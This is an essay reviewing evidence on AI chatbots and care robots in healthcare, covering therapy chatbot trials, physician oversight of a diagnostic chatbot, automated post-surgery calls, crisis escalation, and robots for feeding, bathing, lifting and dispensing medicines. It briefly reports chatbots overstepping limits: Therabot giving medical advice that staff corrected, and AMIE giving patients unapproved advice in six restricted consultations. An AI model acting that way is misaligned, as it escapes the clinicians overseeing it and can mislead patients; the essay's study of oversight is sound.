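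Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are changes within the Therabot group, but people on the waiting list also improved. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives both groups' results on a 27-point depression questionnaire. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, so the waiting-list group improved more than half as much as the Therabot group.

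The remaining difference is still large enough to matter. For anxiety and weight concerns, the groups differed at four weeks by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. But everyone knew who had the chatbot, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy trial are probably more open to AI than most patients. The trial also compared the chatbot with waiting, not with seeing a therapist.

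In a 2026 trial, distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks had lower anxiety scores at the end than students in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Group therapy is a harder comparison, so this is better evidence that AI can compete with human care. However, members of a group share their therapist's attention, so one-to-one therapy might have done better.

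Staff were part of the treatment in the Therabot trial. They checked every reply after the participant had received it, and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, personally monitored all the messages. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, such as when it gave medical advice.

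Participants sent 260 messages each on average, so staff intervened about once for every thousand messages. That is about one intervention for every four people with access to Therabot, although some people may have needed more than one.

At most 28 of the 106 participants needed a correction or a safety contact, so staff probably account for little of the average improvement, and an unsupervised Therabot might well have produced similar averages. But the trial can't show what would have happened in those 28 cases if staff hadn't been reading the messages. A person whose suicidal message goes unanswered may die without changing the average much, so good average results are weak evidence that a chatbot is safe without staff.

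Researchers could separate the chatbot's effect from the staff's by testing the chatbot with and without staff support. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* made a similar comparison in hospital clinics between patients who used a chatbot alone, patients who used it with staff support and patients who had no chatbot. It excluded patients with psychological disorders. In a therapy trial, nobody would read any suicidal messages from the unsupervised group, so an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse approval. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, said in Dartmouth's account that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) still included the researchers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without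 clinician oversight.

### Reading everything becomes expensive

If 10,000 people used Therabot as heavily as the trial's participants did, they would send about 2.6 million messages over the same period. If staff needed ten seconds to check each reply, checking them all would take about 7,200 hours, or 45 people working full time for four weeks. At the trial's rate, staff would also have to deal with about 1,400 safety concerns.

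*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching tool that clients of Grow Therapy, an American company, use between sessions with their human therapists. The company combined automated and human checks across 352,649 conversations, and the paper argues that clinicians can't review every output at this scale. Grow Therapy has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the number of conversations supports it. A missed remark is less dangerous for these clients than for someone with only the app, because they have a therapist who will see them again.

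When software chooses what staff read, a user's safety depends on what the software misses. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial at outpatient reception with 2,185 patients. One group mostly talked to an audio chatbot, and a nurse reviewed or changed its answer at once if the software flagged the answer as uncertain. The other group dealt only with nurses. Patients with the chatbot were more satisfied (3.91 against 3.39), and negative emotions appeared in 2.4% of cases instead of 7.8%. But the software failed to flag six of 40 replies that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. The comparison is also less reliable than the number of patients suggests, because only 20 nurses rotated between the groups and the analysis doesn't seem to have allowed for differences between nurses or shifts.

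A provider could instead limit when people can use the chatbot. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial on the Chinese messaging platform QQ, researchers opened access only for scheduled sessions. This would let a provider have a clinician on duty for every session, but users would lose access at any hour, which is one of the main attractions of software. Therabot's users wrote more at times such as the middle of the night, when they were more likely to feel unwell.

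### Approving the advice, or watching the chat

Most medical advice can wait a few hours, which gives a physician time to check it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, designed to use this delay for physician review. Guardrailed AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history but is supposed to give no diagnosis or recommendation. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times before the patient sees it. After the chat, AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

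The researchers tested this in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under the same restriction. AMIE gave no individual advice in 90.0% of consultations, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the physicians. In its other six consultations, AMIE gave patients advice that no physician had approved.

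AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners wanted it to ask about, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians, but it still missed more than a third. If nobody asks a man when his headache began, the transcript won't show that it began suddenly, so the overseeing physician has to notice that the question is missing.

Independent raters found that the overseeing physicians improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 AMIE scenarios and made it worse in 13. The raters approved of the final decision in only half of the scenarios. Automation bias would explain accepting bad proposals, but the physicians also made good ones worse. A physician's approval still means that someone is accountable for the advice, even when it does not improve the diagnosis.

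Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues say their experiment probably underestimates clinicians because it didn't reproduce the way they normally work. After a year of using the system, physicians might make better edits or stop editing altogether.

Brodeur and colleagues then tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. This version told patients about possible diagnoses during the chat, and a physician no longer had to approve them first. Instead, a physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, unseen by the patient. She had to step in if she saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or anyone else, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, she talked to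 the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No supervisor had to stop a chat. Supervisors stepped in three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases. Other physicians, who didn't know which plans were AMIE's, found the human doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective but saw no significant difference in safety.

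A hundred chats without a stop is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a fairly common problem. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. The clinic booked 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 3% of those would be more than 40 patients.

Clinic staff had also ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them. Even so, two of the 114 people who started had to leave because the chat turned to pregnancy or mental health, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit. Patients don't always tell a receptionist what is really wrong, so a chatbot built to ask about coughs and sore knees needs a plan for when they bring up something else.

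Having a physician watch each chat live made sense for the first trial with patients, but it took up the physician's time throughout the chat. To save that time, a clinic might rely on the patient's own doctor to read the transcript before the appointment. In the Boston study, the doctors said in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read it. If AMIE had recorded a warning sign in one of those transcripts, the doctor would have learned of it only by asking the patient again.

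### Telephone calls after surgery

A follow-up call after routine surgery is easier to automate than therapy, because staff know the questions in advance. Dora, a British system, telephones patients three or four weeks after uncomplicated cataract surgery. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Dora asks about redness, pain, problems with vision, flashing lights and floaters. Fixed rules turn the answers into a pass or a fail, and a clinician reviews the result. A planned multilingual version will use a language model for the conversation but keep the fixed rules for the decision, so a persuasive or rambling answer should be less likely to change the result.

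The main trial, by Meinert and colleagues, compared Dora's decisions with those of clinicians who supervised the calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* reports that Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further care and correctly cleared 86% of those who didn't. Of the 202 patients, 195 completed the call without a clinician taking over. Dora would have discharged four patients whom the clinician wanted to follow up, but none turned out to need further review.

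Another result concerns the limits of telephone calls in general. Dora would have discharged 117 patients, and eleven of them later had unexpected changes to their care. The supervising clinicians would have discharged all eleven too. Having a human on the call evidently didn't help these patients, but someone examining their eyes might have.

If a hospital used Dora for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 needed further care, Dora would flag 94 of those 100 and 126 who did not need it. Staff would follow up 220 people instead of 1,000, but six patients who needed care would be among the 780 Dora cleared. A clinician who reads the summaries may not find those six, because a summary that records no pain or redness gives her little reason to doubt it. The hospital can protect them better by telling every patient which symptoms to report and giving them a phone number that a person answers.

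The savings also depend on when the call takes place. In a Dutch study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, Dora called one week after surgery and cleared 36 patients, or 41.4%, so about six in ten would still have needed a call from a clinician. The Dutch paper puts the staff savings in the British trial at $47.78 per patient.

Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that Duke is extending an AI voice agent that handles patients' calls to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That is an improvement if most of the diverted callers wanted to move an appointment, but a patient on chemotherapy who has a fever may need treatment within the hour, and the pilot figure doesn't show how quickly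 such patients reached a nurse. Duke could measure this by timing how long callers wait for a nurse after they first mention a fever.

Developers often test such agents on clinicians before patients use them. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a safety evaluation of one AI care agent with more than 300,000 interactions, and claims that it was the largest in healthcare AI. At one stage, clinicians talked to the agent and flagged safety concerns. A clinician playing a patient knows that a fever matters more than a sore mouth and will probably report it clearly, but a real patient may talk about her mouth for four minutes and mention the fever just before hanging up.

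AI can also help a service decide which patients get more of a therapist's time. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a trial by Piette and colleagues in which software used pain patients' feedback to adjust the type and intensity of their next contact. Patients did no worse than with standard CBT by telephone, and the approach took much less of therapists' time.

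### The same words from a person or a machine

Experiments with written messages bear on John Danaher's view that a carer's behaviour is what counts, because they can keep the words the same and change only the apparent author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from a human or from AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

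Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, varied both who wrote a message and whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a human. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard if they thought a message came from AI. A lonely person might therefore get more comfort from a well-written AI message than from a clumsy human one, and still more if she wrongly believes a person wrote the AI message.

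The label effect could be a prejudice that will fade as people get used to AI, as Danaher could reply, but readers also have a reason for it. They usually take a message of sympathy to mean that someone has spent time thinking about them. If nobody has, it isn't unreasonable for them to value the message less when they find out.

Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated a reply labeled as human-written less empathic and supportive when they suspected the writer had used AI. A nurse's approval therefore probably doesn't give a message written by AI the full value of one she wrote herself. A provider could preserve that value by sending the message under her name and not mentioning the AI, but the patient would then be comforted by a mistaken belief that she wrote it. Illinois's therapy law also might not allow the arrangement, even if she checked every word.

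An honest note could say that AI drafted the reply and that Maria, the patient's nurse, has read what the patient wrote. How comforting this is depends on whether Maria really has read it. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) points out that internet-based CBT reaches fewer people because therapists spend so long reading what patients write and drafting replies. If a therapist spends five minutes reading and ten writing, an AI draft could save most of the writing time. But if she also has to cut back on reading, the patient loses the person who knew how their week went.

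Patients also need to know who reads their words and when. The consent form in the smoking study said that staff would review participants' conversations and monitor them twice a week. Participants could work out from this that a message sent on Friday night might go unread for days, but they might not realise that staff were looking for alarming comments by the chatbot, not by them. A clearer notice would appear where patients type and say something like, "Staff read these chats on Mondays and Thursdays. To talk to someone now, press here."

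Some people may hold back or stop writing if they are told that a nurse will read their messages. The title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who turned to chatbots for emotional support, suggests that some may prefer to confide in software because they feel like a burden to others. But if the provider doesn't tell them about the nurse, they can't decide who reads their messages.

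### When a person has to join at once

Having a clinician approve what the AI proposes before anyone acts on it works well for advice that can wait and that the clinician can check against the record, such as a diagnosis, a change of medicine or a therapist's weekly written reply. Staff can review a conversation afterwards if a mistake would do little harm before someone noticed it. For example, a nurse probably doesn't need to read every line the same day when a man practises breathing exercises with a chatbot or asks it when he can swim after eye surgery.

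Reviewers can learn a lot about the software by checking its replies afterwards. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot in which researchers later checked all the AI-generated text and found no violations of the technical safety rules. If they had found a dangerous reply, they could have fixed the software, but the user would have read the reply long before.

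Neither arrangement works for someone who is about to kill himself. Approval would make him wait for every reply, and a later review would come too late. A service should bring a person into the conversation immediately if the user:

- expresses suicidal intent or threatens to hurt someone else
- discloses abuse or neglect
- describes a possible emergency, such as chest pain, severe bleeding or a severe allergic reaction
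- seems out of touch with reality or too confused to follow the conversation
- becomes seriously distressed by the chatbot
- asks for a human

Several systems already follow parts of this list. The Boston supervisors had to act on threats of harm and on distress caused by the chat. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a small trial of group CBT, the therapists had software that flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate human follow-up.

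People disagree more about what the software should do until the human arrives. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) presents a design for software that answers patients who have left hospital. The software uses fixed rules to send messages about life-threatening problems straight to a clinician, without letting a language model reply. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) objects to chatbots that respond to a crisis only with a standard hotline referral. It argues that this mainly protects the developer from liability and may harm users who have nowhere else to turn. Therabot took a middle course. Crisis Now reports that users in a crisis could keep talking to it while it tried to help.

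When a user says he wants to die, the software's response should depend on how soon a clinician can join. If one joins within seconds, the software has no reason to keep talking. If it takes three minutes, the user shouldn't be left with only a telephone number. The software can keep talking to him, using words that clinicians wrote beforehand, and tell him truthfully that someone is coming. A general chatbot with no staff can't promise this, so the objection to giving only a telephone number is strongest there. For a provider that sells supervised therapy, the same objection is a reason to have someone on duty.

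If a woman writes late at night that she has a box of tablets next to her, the software alerts the clinician on duty and asks the woman whether she has taken any. The clinician telephones her within two minutes and keeps her talking while a colleague sends an ambulance. The service therefore needs her telephone number and her current location, which may not be her home address. In the Boston study, the clinic had to cancel one telehealth appointment because the patient turned out not to be in Massachusetts. The clinician can listen and persuade by telephone but can't take the tablets away, so someone also has to go to the woman.

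Detection will never be perfect, so a provider has to decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept in order to miss fewer emergencies. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot with a deliberately sensitive detector, 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none of the participants needed a telephone call. At that rate, a service with 10,000 users would get alerts for 800 of them, and probably more if it accepted people with suicidal thoughts, whom the pilot excluded. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a separate safety layer in simulated conversations. The layer made failures to escalate less likely. The estimated share of unnecessary escalations rose from 6.5% to 8.1%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true share may have fallen. For suicidal intent, a few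 more unnecessary calls seem acceptable if fewer cases are missed.

Abuse needs a different response, because the abuser may be in the room. Suppose an automated caller asks a woman about her eyes after cataract surgery, and she says that her son is withholding her eye drops until she agrees to sign over the house. A check for only redness and pain might miss this. The system should transfer her to a nurse without pressing her for details. It should not promise to keep what she said secret, since staff may have a duty to act on it.

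The nurse should start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the woman is alone and whether she is safe tonight. If the line goes dead, the nurse can ring back instead of texting, because the woman's son may read her phone and a message about abuse could put her in danger. If he answers, the nurse can say she is calling about the eye drops.

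## Feeding, washing, lifting and giving medicines by machine

A nurse can find out by telephone that a woman isn't getting her eye drops, but somebody still has to put them in. Machines already do some of this hands-on care. How safely they can do it without a carer nearby depends partly on who controls them. A person who tells a robot arm when to bring the next spoonful can also tell it to wait, while someone hanging in a hoist can do very little if something goes wrong.

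Any of these machines may also stop halfway. *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion from the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, recommends protective measures such as an emergency shutdown. But shutting a machine down doesn't always make the person safe, since a hoist that stops can leave someone in the air. For each task, the provider has to decide what position the machine should stop in and who will finish the job.

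### Eating with a robot arm

Obi is a robot arm that stands on a table, scoops food from a bowl and carries it to the user's mouth. It is on sale, but the published trials are small. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes one in which 11 older adults controlled an Obi by talking to it. Another system, FEAST, has software that adjusts the robot when users say or type how they want to eat. Its developers tried it at home for five days with two disabled people who worked with the team as community researchers. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), four residents of a home in Virginia and their occupational therapists compared Obi's ordinary spoon with a new design.

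A feeding robot can make someone who can't lift her arms much more independent. She can stop to finish a sentence or choose what to eat next, rather than eating when a carer has time and at the carer's speed. Researchers have also taken feeding robots into offices and cafeterias, where a user could have lunch with colleagues without asking one of them to feed her. The main barriers are cost, complexity and how poorly the robots adapt to different people and places.

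To eat safely, a person has to swallow each mouthful before the next one arrives, so a good carer watches for the swallow and waits. A robot on a timer would bring the next spoonful regardless, so researchers are looking for ways to detect when the user is ready. *WAFFLE* (2025), for example, uses a device worn by the user to estimate when to offer the next bite. Users can also set the pace themselves by asking for each spoonful, but someone with dementia may open their mouth for more while it is still full. Human carers get the pace wrong too, and unlike a robot, they may feel pressed to hurry when they have four people to feed in 40 minutes.

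Choking is the strongest reason to keep someone in the room. A person whose airway is completely blocked can't speak, so she can't call for help or tell a voice-controlled robot to stop. Somebody has to notice and give back blows or abdominal thrusts within a minute or two. Food can also enter the airway without making her cough, and cause pneumonia days later.

The trials are too small to show how often people choke while using these robots. If both FEAST users ate three meals a day with the robot for five days, that would be 30 meals. If one meal in 1,000 led to choking, there would be a 97% chance of no choking in those 30 meals.

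Someone who swallows well and controls the robot arm may reasonably choose to eat alone, as most people sometimes do. But a person with a swallowing problem needs a carer at the table. Because the robot lifts the food, the carer is free to talk to them and watch them swallow.

If a feeding robot's arm stops, the spoon may be in the mouth of someone who can't turn her head away. The arm should therefore give way to a light push, and she needs a stop switch she can work with whatever movement she has. After the arm stops, a carer has to feed her the rest of the meal. The home shouldn't assume from the robot's log that she has eaten, because the log may record that lunch began but not how much she swallowed.

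### Washing, and seeing the skin

Robots that wash people in bed are still at the research stage. *Manip4Care* (2025) describes early demonstrations of a robot with a soft attachment cleaning a person's arm. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) is about recording how people bathe someone and transferring this to a robot. The automatic baths that Stokes and Palmer mention avoid much of the difficulty because the bather sits in the machine, which doesn't have to follow the shape of her body, though she may need a carer to help her in and out.

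An arm is relatively easy to wash, but washing an armpit or the back requires moving the person's limbs or rolling her over, which can hurt if her joints are stiff. In 2025, *Manip4Care* reported no known general method for a robot arm to reposition a person's limbs, and proposed one.

This limitation affects who will find a pressure sore. These sores form where a bone presses the skin against a mattress or chair, often on the heels, the hips and the base of the spine. A robot that washes an arm doesn't go near those areas. If a carer rolls the woman over so the robot can wash her back, the carer will see her skin, but the robot will save the carer little time. An automatic bath could save more time, but somebody would have to check her heels separately.

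A robot may also take over the parts of a wash that people can still do themselves. Many people who can't wash their own back can still wash an arm or their face. A robot that does only these easier parts could leave them with less to do for themselves and still dependent on a carer for the rest. The German Ethics Council warns that care which does as much as possible for people makes it harder for them to keep or regain their abilities.

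Some people would accept these drawbacks to avoid having a carer see them naked. The German Ethics Council argues that separating the practical work from the carer's physical presence can even improve the relationship between the carer and the person receiving care, because that person can decide how close she wants the carer to be. But the Council also points out that care robots often need monitoring equipment, and that people who have agreed to monitoring don't always know when it is recording. A bathing robot has to sense where the body is, possibly with a camera, so the home should choose one that keeps no pictures if possible.

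If a bathing machine stops halfway, the woman using it may be wet, cold and undressed, with soap in her eyes. A robot that is holding her arm should lower it gently, since letting go could hurt her and stopping in place would trap her. The bath must keep the water at a safe temperature and be able to drain without power. Someone has to be close enough to bring a towel within a minute or two, which in practice means just outside the door. Because she chose the machine to avoid being seen, staff should ask her beforehand who she would want to come in if it stops.

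### Why lifting can take two people

The lifting machines in everyday use mostly help carers rather than replace them. A carer puts a sling around the person, attaches it to a powered hoist and works the controls. Exoskeletons are mechanical frames that support the wearer's movements. In 2020 the German Ethics Council considered them promising but at an early stage of development. A carer who wears one still lifts the patient with her own hands and can talk to the patient throughout, while the frame takes some of the strain off her back.

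One carer can work a hoist but may not be able to do everything else the lift requires. While she holds the controls, someone else may have to guide the patient's legs around the frame, support his head, keep a catheter tube from catching and check that the sling hasn't slipped. If he panics and grabs the bar, one person has to calm him and free his hand while the other stops the hoist. A supervisor on video could also stop the hoist but couldn't hold him steady.

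Not everyone needs two carers for a hoist lift. A calm man who can hold up his head and follow instructions may be safe with one, especially if the hoist runs on a ceiling track and nobody has to push it. Requiring two for every lift can leave him waiting half an hour for the toilet because the second carer is busy. The home should decide how many carers each person needs, and reconsider if the person becomes weaker or more confused.

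The German Ethics Council notes that a lifting machine may remove the physical contact carers often use to reassure people. It also thinks a lifting robot could do enough of the physical work to let the carer concentrate on the person. Whether she does may depend on where she stands, because the patient can't see her face if the controls are on a cable behind him.

The best reason to have a second carer within call is that a hoist may stop mid-lift, and the first carer can't leave a man hanging in a sling to fetch a spare battery. Staff need a way to lower him by hand, and they should keep the bed or chair beneath him for as much of the lift as possible. Such failures may be rare for each patient but fairly common for a home, so night staff should practise lowering someone by hand before they have to do it. As an invented example, if a hoist fails once in 2,000 lifts and a home does 80 lifts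 a day, the home will have a failure every 25 days on average.

### Touch by people and by objects

If machines wash and lift people, carers will touch them less. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health benefits* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. For adults, the overall benefit was 0.52 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which researchers usually call medium. Touch helped most with pain, depression, anxiety and fatigue.

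Some of the studies tested touch by objects or robots, so the researchers could compare these with touch by people.

| Who or what touched the adult | Physical health benefit (95% confidence interval) | Mental health benefit (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) |
| An object or robot | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) |

Touch by a human and touch by an object or robot had similar physical benefits, but human touch did more for mental health. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person touched by a human had better mental health than 72% of people who received no touch. For touch by an object or robot, the figure was 63%, so it still seems to do some good.

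Packheiser and colleagues warn that the difference in mental health could be a false positive, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.022) and they ran many tests without correcting for their number. Only about 14 of the 85 adult studies involved objects or robots. Participants also knew whether anyone was touching them, so their expectations may have contributed to the benefits.

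Even if the difference is real, a care home can't use it to predict what will happen when a machine takes over the morning wash. Most of the adult studies tested massage. The typical session lasted 20 minutes and very few lasted under five, whereas a carer who helps someone into a chair may touch him for a few seconds. The researchers measured effects soon after the touch, so the studies don't show what a year with less of it would do. Touch also has to be pleasant to help, and people often dislike being washed by a stranger.

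Adults benefited about as much from the touch of a health professional (0.50) as from that of someone they knew (0.51), so it doesn't have to come from family. Benefits increased with the number of sessions but not with their length. A resident who prefers to bathe alone might therefore get more from a regular hand massage than from a hurried wash, though these studies didn't compare the two.

### Medicines from a locked machine

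Machines have advanced furthest in giving medicines, because handing over tablets requires no contact with the body. One example is the Evondos robot, which stands on a table in the client's home. Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals' use of working time*, studied it in eastern Finland. A pharmacy packs the tablets for each dose into a bag, and a carer loads two weeks of bags into the robot. At the right time, the robot gives spoken instructions and releases a bag. If the client doesn't take the bag after several reminders, the robot locks and only staff can open it.

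Before the robots arrived, 64 clients received 878 medicine visits over five weekdays, or nearly three a day each. Two months later, they received 66 over five weekdays, or about one each. Visits to a comparison group of 46 clients hardly changed. The study wasn't randomised, and it didn't measure whether clients took their medicines correctly.

In a Canadian trial, *Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system*, Arain, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 50 people who took at least five medicines to use an electronic dispenser or continue with their usual method for six months. Recorded adherence was 98.35% with the dispenser and 91.17% with the usual method. At about three dosing times a day, this would mean missing about nine doses in six months instead of 48.

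However, the trial measured the two groups differently. The dispenser recorded a dose as taken if the user removed the pouch within two hours, even if they never swallowed the medicine. People in the other group marked missed doses on a calendar, and may have forgotten to mark some. A third of participants also dropped out. The dispenser probably helped people remember, but the trial can't show that they swallowed 98% of their doses.

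Both studies left out many of the people a carer might worry about most. The Finnish staff didn't propose the robot to clients with memory disorders or poor eyesight, and the Canadian trial excluded people with moderate or severe cognitive impairment. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, say existing devices are often unsuitable for people with cognitive impairment. They tested a system meant for people with dementia, but some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Swedish care staff in *It is a matter of convenience* described a simpler arrangement, in which a carer uses her phone to unlock a medicine cabinet in the person's home and helps the person take the medicines.

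If a dispenser jams or loses power, the user needs to get her medicines without taking a dose twice. The Canadian participants had 24-hour telephone support and could remove a cartridge labelled with the names and times of their medicines. That works for someone who can read the label and remember whether she has taken the morning tablets. For anyone else, a carer has to come. How soon depends on the medicine, because a vitamin can wait until the next day but a late epilepsy tablet could lead to a seizure.

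### Watching someone swallow

For some illnesses, clinics want stronger evidence than an empty pouch that a patient has taken the medicine. Tuberculosis patients take antibiotics for months, and irregular doses can allow resistant bacteria to develop. When patients are at high risk of missing doses, health workers have therefore long watched them swallow their tablets, a practice called directly observed treatment.

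*Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Story, Aldridge and colleagues, 2019) compared video with in-person observation in a randomised trial of 226 patients at 22 English clinics. Patients in the video group filmed themselves taking every dose, and staff watched the clips later. In the other group, a worker watched in person three to five times a week. The trial's main measure was how many patients completed at least 80% of their scheduled observations over two months.

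| Patients included | Video | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trial | 70% | 31% |
| Those who completed at least a week | 77% | 63% |
| The same patients, counting only doses that staff saw them swallow | 67% | 63% |

Video did better mainly because more people started. With video, 90% of patients completed at least a week, compared with 49% in person. The last row leaves out clips that staff couldn't open because of a technical fault, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Video was easier to keep up, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how many completed treatment, and the trial doesn't show that video cured more people.

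In-person observation of patients taking their medicine is often incomplete. In *A Comprehensive App That Improves Tuberculosis Treatment Management Through Video-Observed Therapy*, 55% of patients assigned to in-person observation had fewer than half their doses observed, often because they refused to come to the clinic every day. In the same group, 74% said they had missed no doses, which may have been true, but nobody could check.

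An ingestion sensor can confirm doses without a camera. *Digital adherence technology to improve medication adherence in tuberculosis patients* reports a trial with 61 participants in which the sensor confirmed 93% of prescribed doses, compared with 63% under direct observation. Everyone in the sensor group preferred the sensor.

None of these methods deals with a patient who has decided not to take the medicine. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* notes that people may skip doses on purpose as well as forget them. A nurse in the room can ask why, and if she learns that the tablets make the patient sick, she can talk to the doctor about changing them. Staff relying on video clips may see only that no clip arrived. Clinics in the English trial also excluded some patients because they thought those patients needed intensive face-to-face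 support, so the trial's results don't apply to them.

### When the machine gives the wrong dose on time

A dispenser can't give a medicine that was left out of the bag. *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine* (Tiirinki and Vuorio, 2026) describes a Finnish case in which a patient's bags were missing a prescribed medicine. The patient's existing medicines had been paused in the ordering system, and the display didn't clearly show which ones. About 120,000 people in Finland receive machine-packed doses from only four packing units. Tiirinki and Vuorio warn that greater reliance on technology can weaken human oversight and let errors go unnoticed.

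*Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* includes a report of a patient whose packs contained twice the necessary dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for two months. The medication list was out of date. A home dispenser that achieved perfect adherence would have given this patient every excessive dose. In other cases, pharmacists noticed before packing the medicines that the prescription didn't match the list.

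These errors happen before the medicine reaches the home, so watching the patient swallow won't prevent them. Someone has to compare the bags with the current prescription, especially after a hospital stay or a change of dose. A carer who loads the robot every two weeks could do this if she has the prescription and enough time. She could also ask about dizziness or bruising, though a daily visitor might have noticed them sooner.

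### Where the saved time goes

The German Ethics Council wants robots to complement care, not replace it. It reasons that good care maintains a person's abilities and takes place in a relationship, and that carers have to adapt even routine tasks as a person's needs change. Robots work best on tasks that can be done exactly the same way each time, and they can't take moral responsibility for what they do. The Council still sees benefits for people who want to depend less on others, and for relatives who might otherwise treat the person badly under the strain of caring for them.

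A machine can "complement" care and still take over a whole task. The Council wants care guidelines to list the activities that technology could take over, completely or partly, and those that should remain free of robots. It opposes a loss of human contact in the person's care overall. It warns that someone who can eat or get dressed with a robot may see her helpers less often, because their employer sends them to do other work. It therefore says that saving money or staff is not a sufficient reason to use robots.

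The Finnish medicine study shows how much time a provider might have to give back. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues report that the average time spent on medicines rose from 6.49 to 16.74 minutes after the robots arrived. They label these figures as five-day averages per client, but that would leave less than 30 seconds for each of the original visits, so they are almost certainly averages per visit. Visits probably became longer because staff had to load the robot and teach the client to use it.

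On this reading, medicine visits to the 64 clients took about 95 hours over five days before the robots were introduced (878 visits averaging 6.49 minutes) and 18 hours two months later (66 visits averaging 16.74 minutes). The paper's main result, which adjusts for the number of visits, is a smaller fall, from 54.2 to 34.9 minutes per client. That adjustment hides much of the robot's effect, because the robot saves time mostly by making visits unnecessary.

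The provider therefore saved about 77 hours, plus travel. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues say that staff could use such time for care that nothing else can replace, but they didn't measure whether staff used it that way. They also acknowledge that fewer visits could make clients lonelier. If staff had spent half of the saved time with these clients, each would have had about 36 more minutes of company over the five days.

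Other providers have adopted medicine technology mainly to cope with their existing workload. A home care manager in *Justification of medication management resource allocation among older people* said the service was moving to pharmacy-packed doses partly to free up working hours. Spending those hours on people who would otherwise get no help may be a good use of them, but the original clients still lose some of the staff's company.

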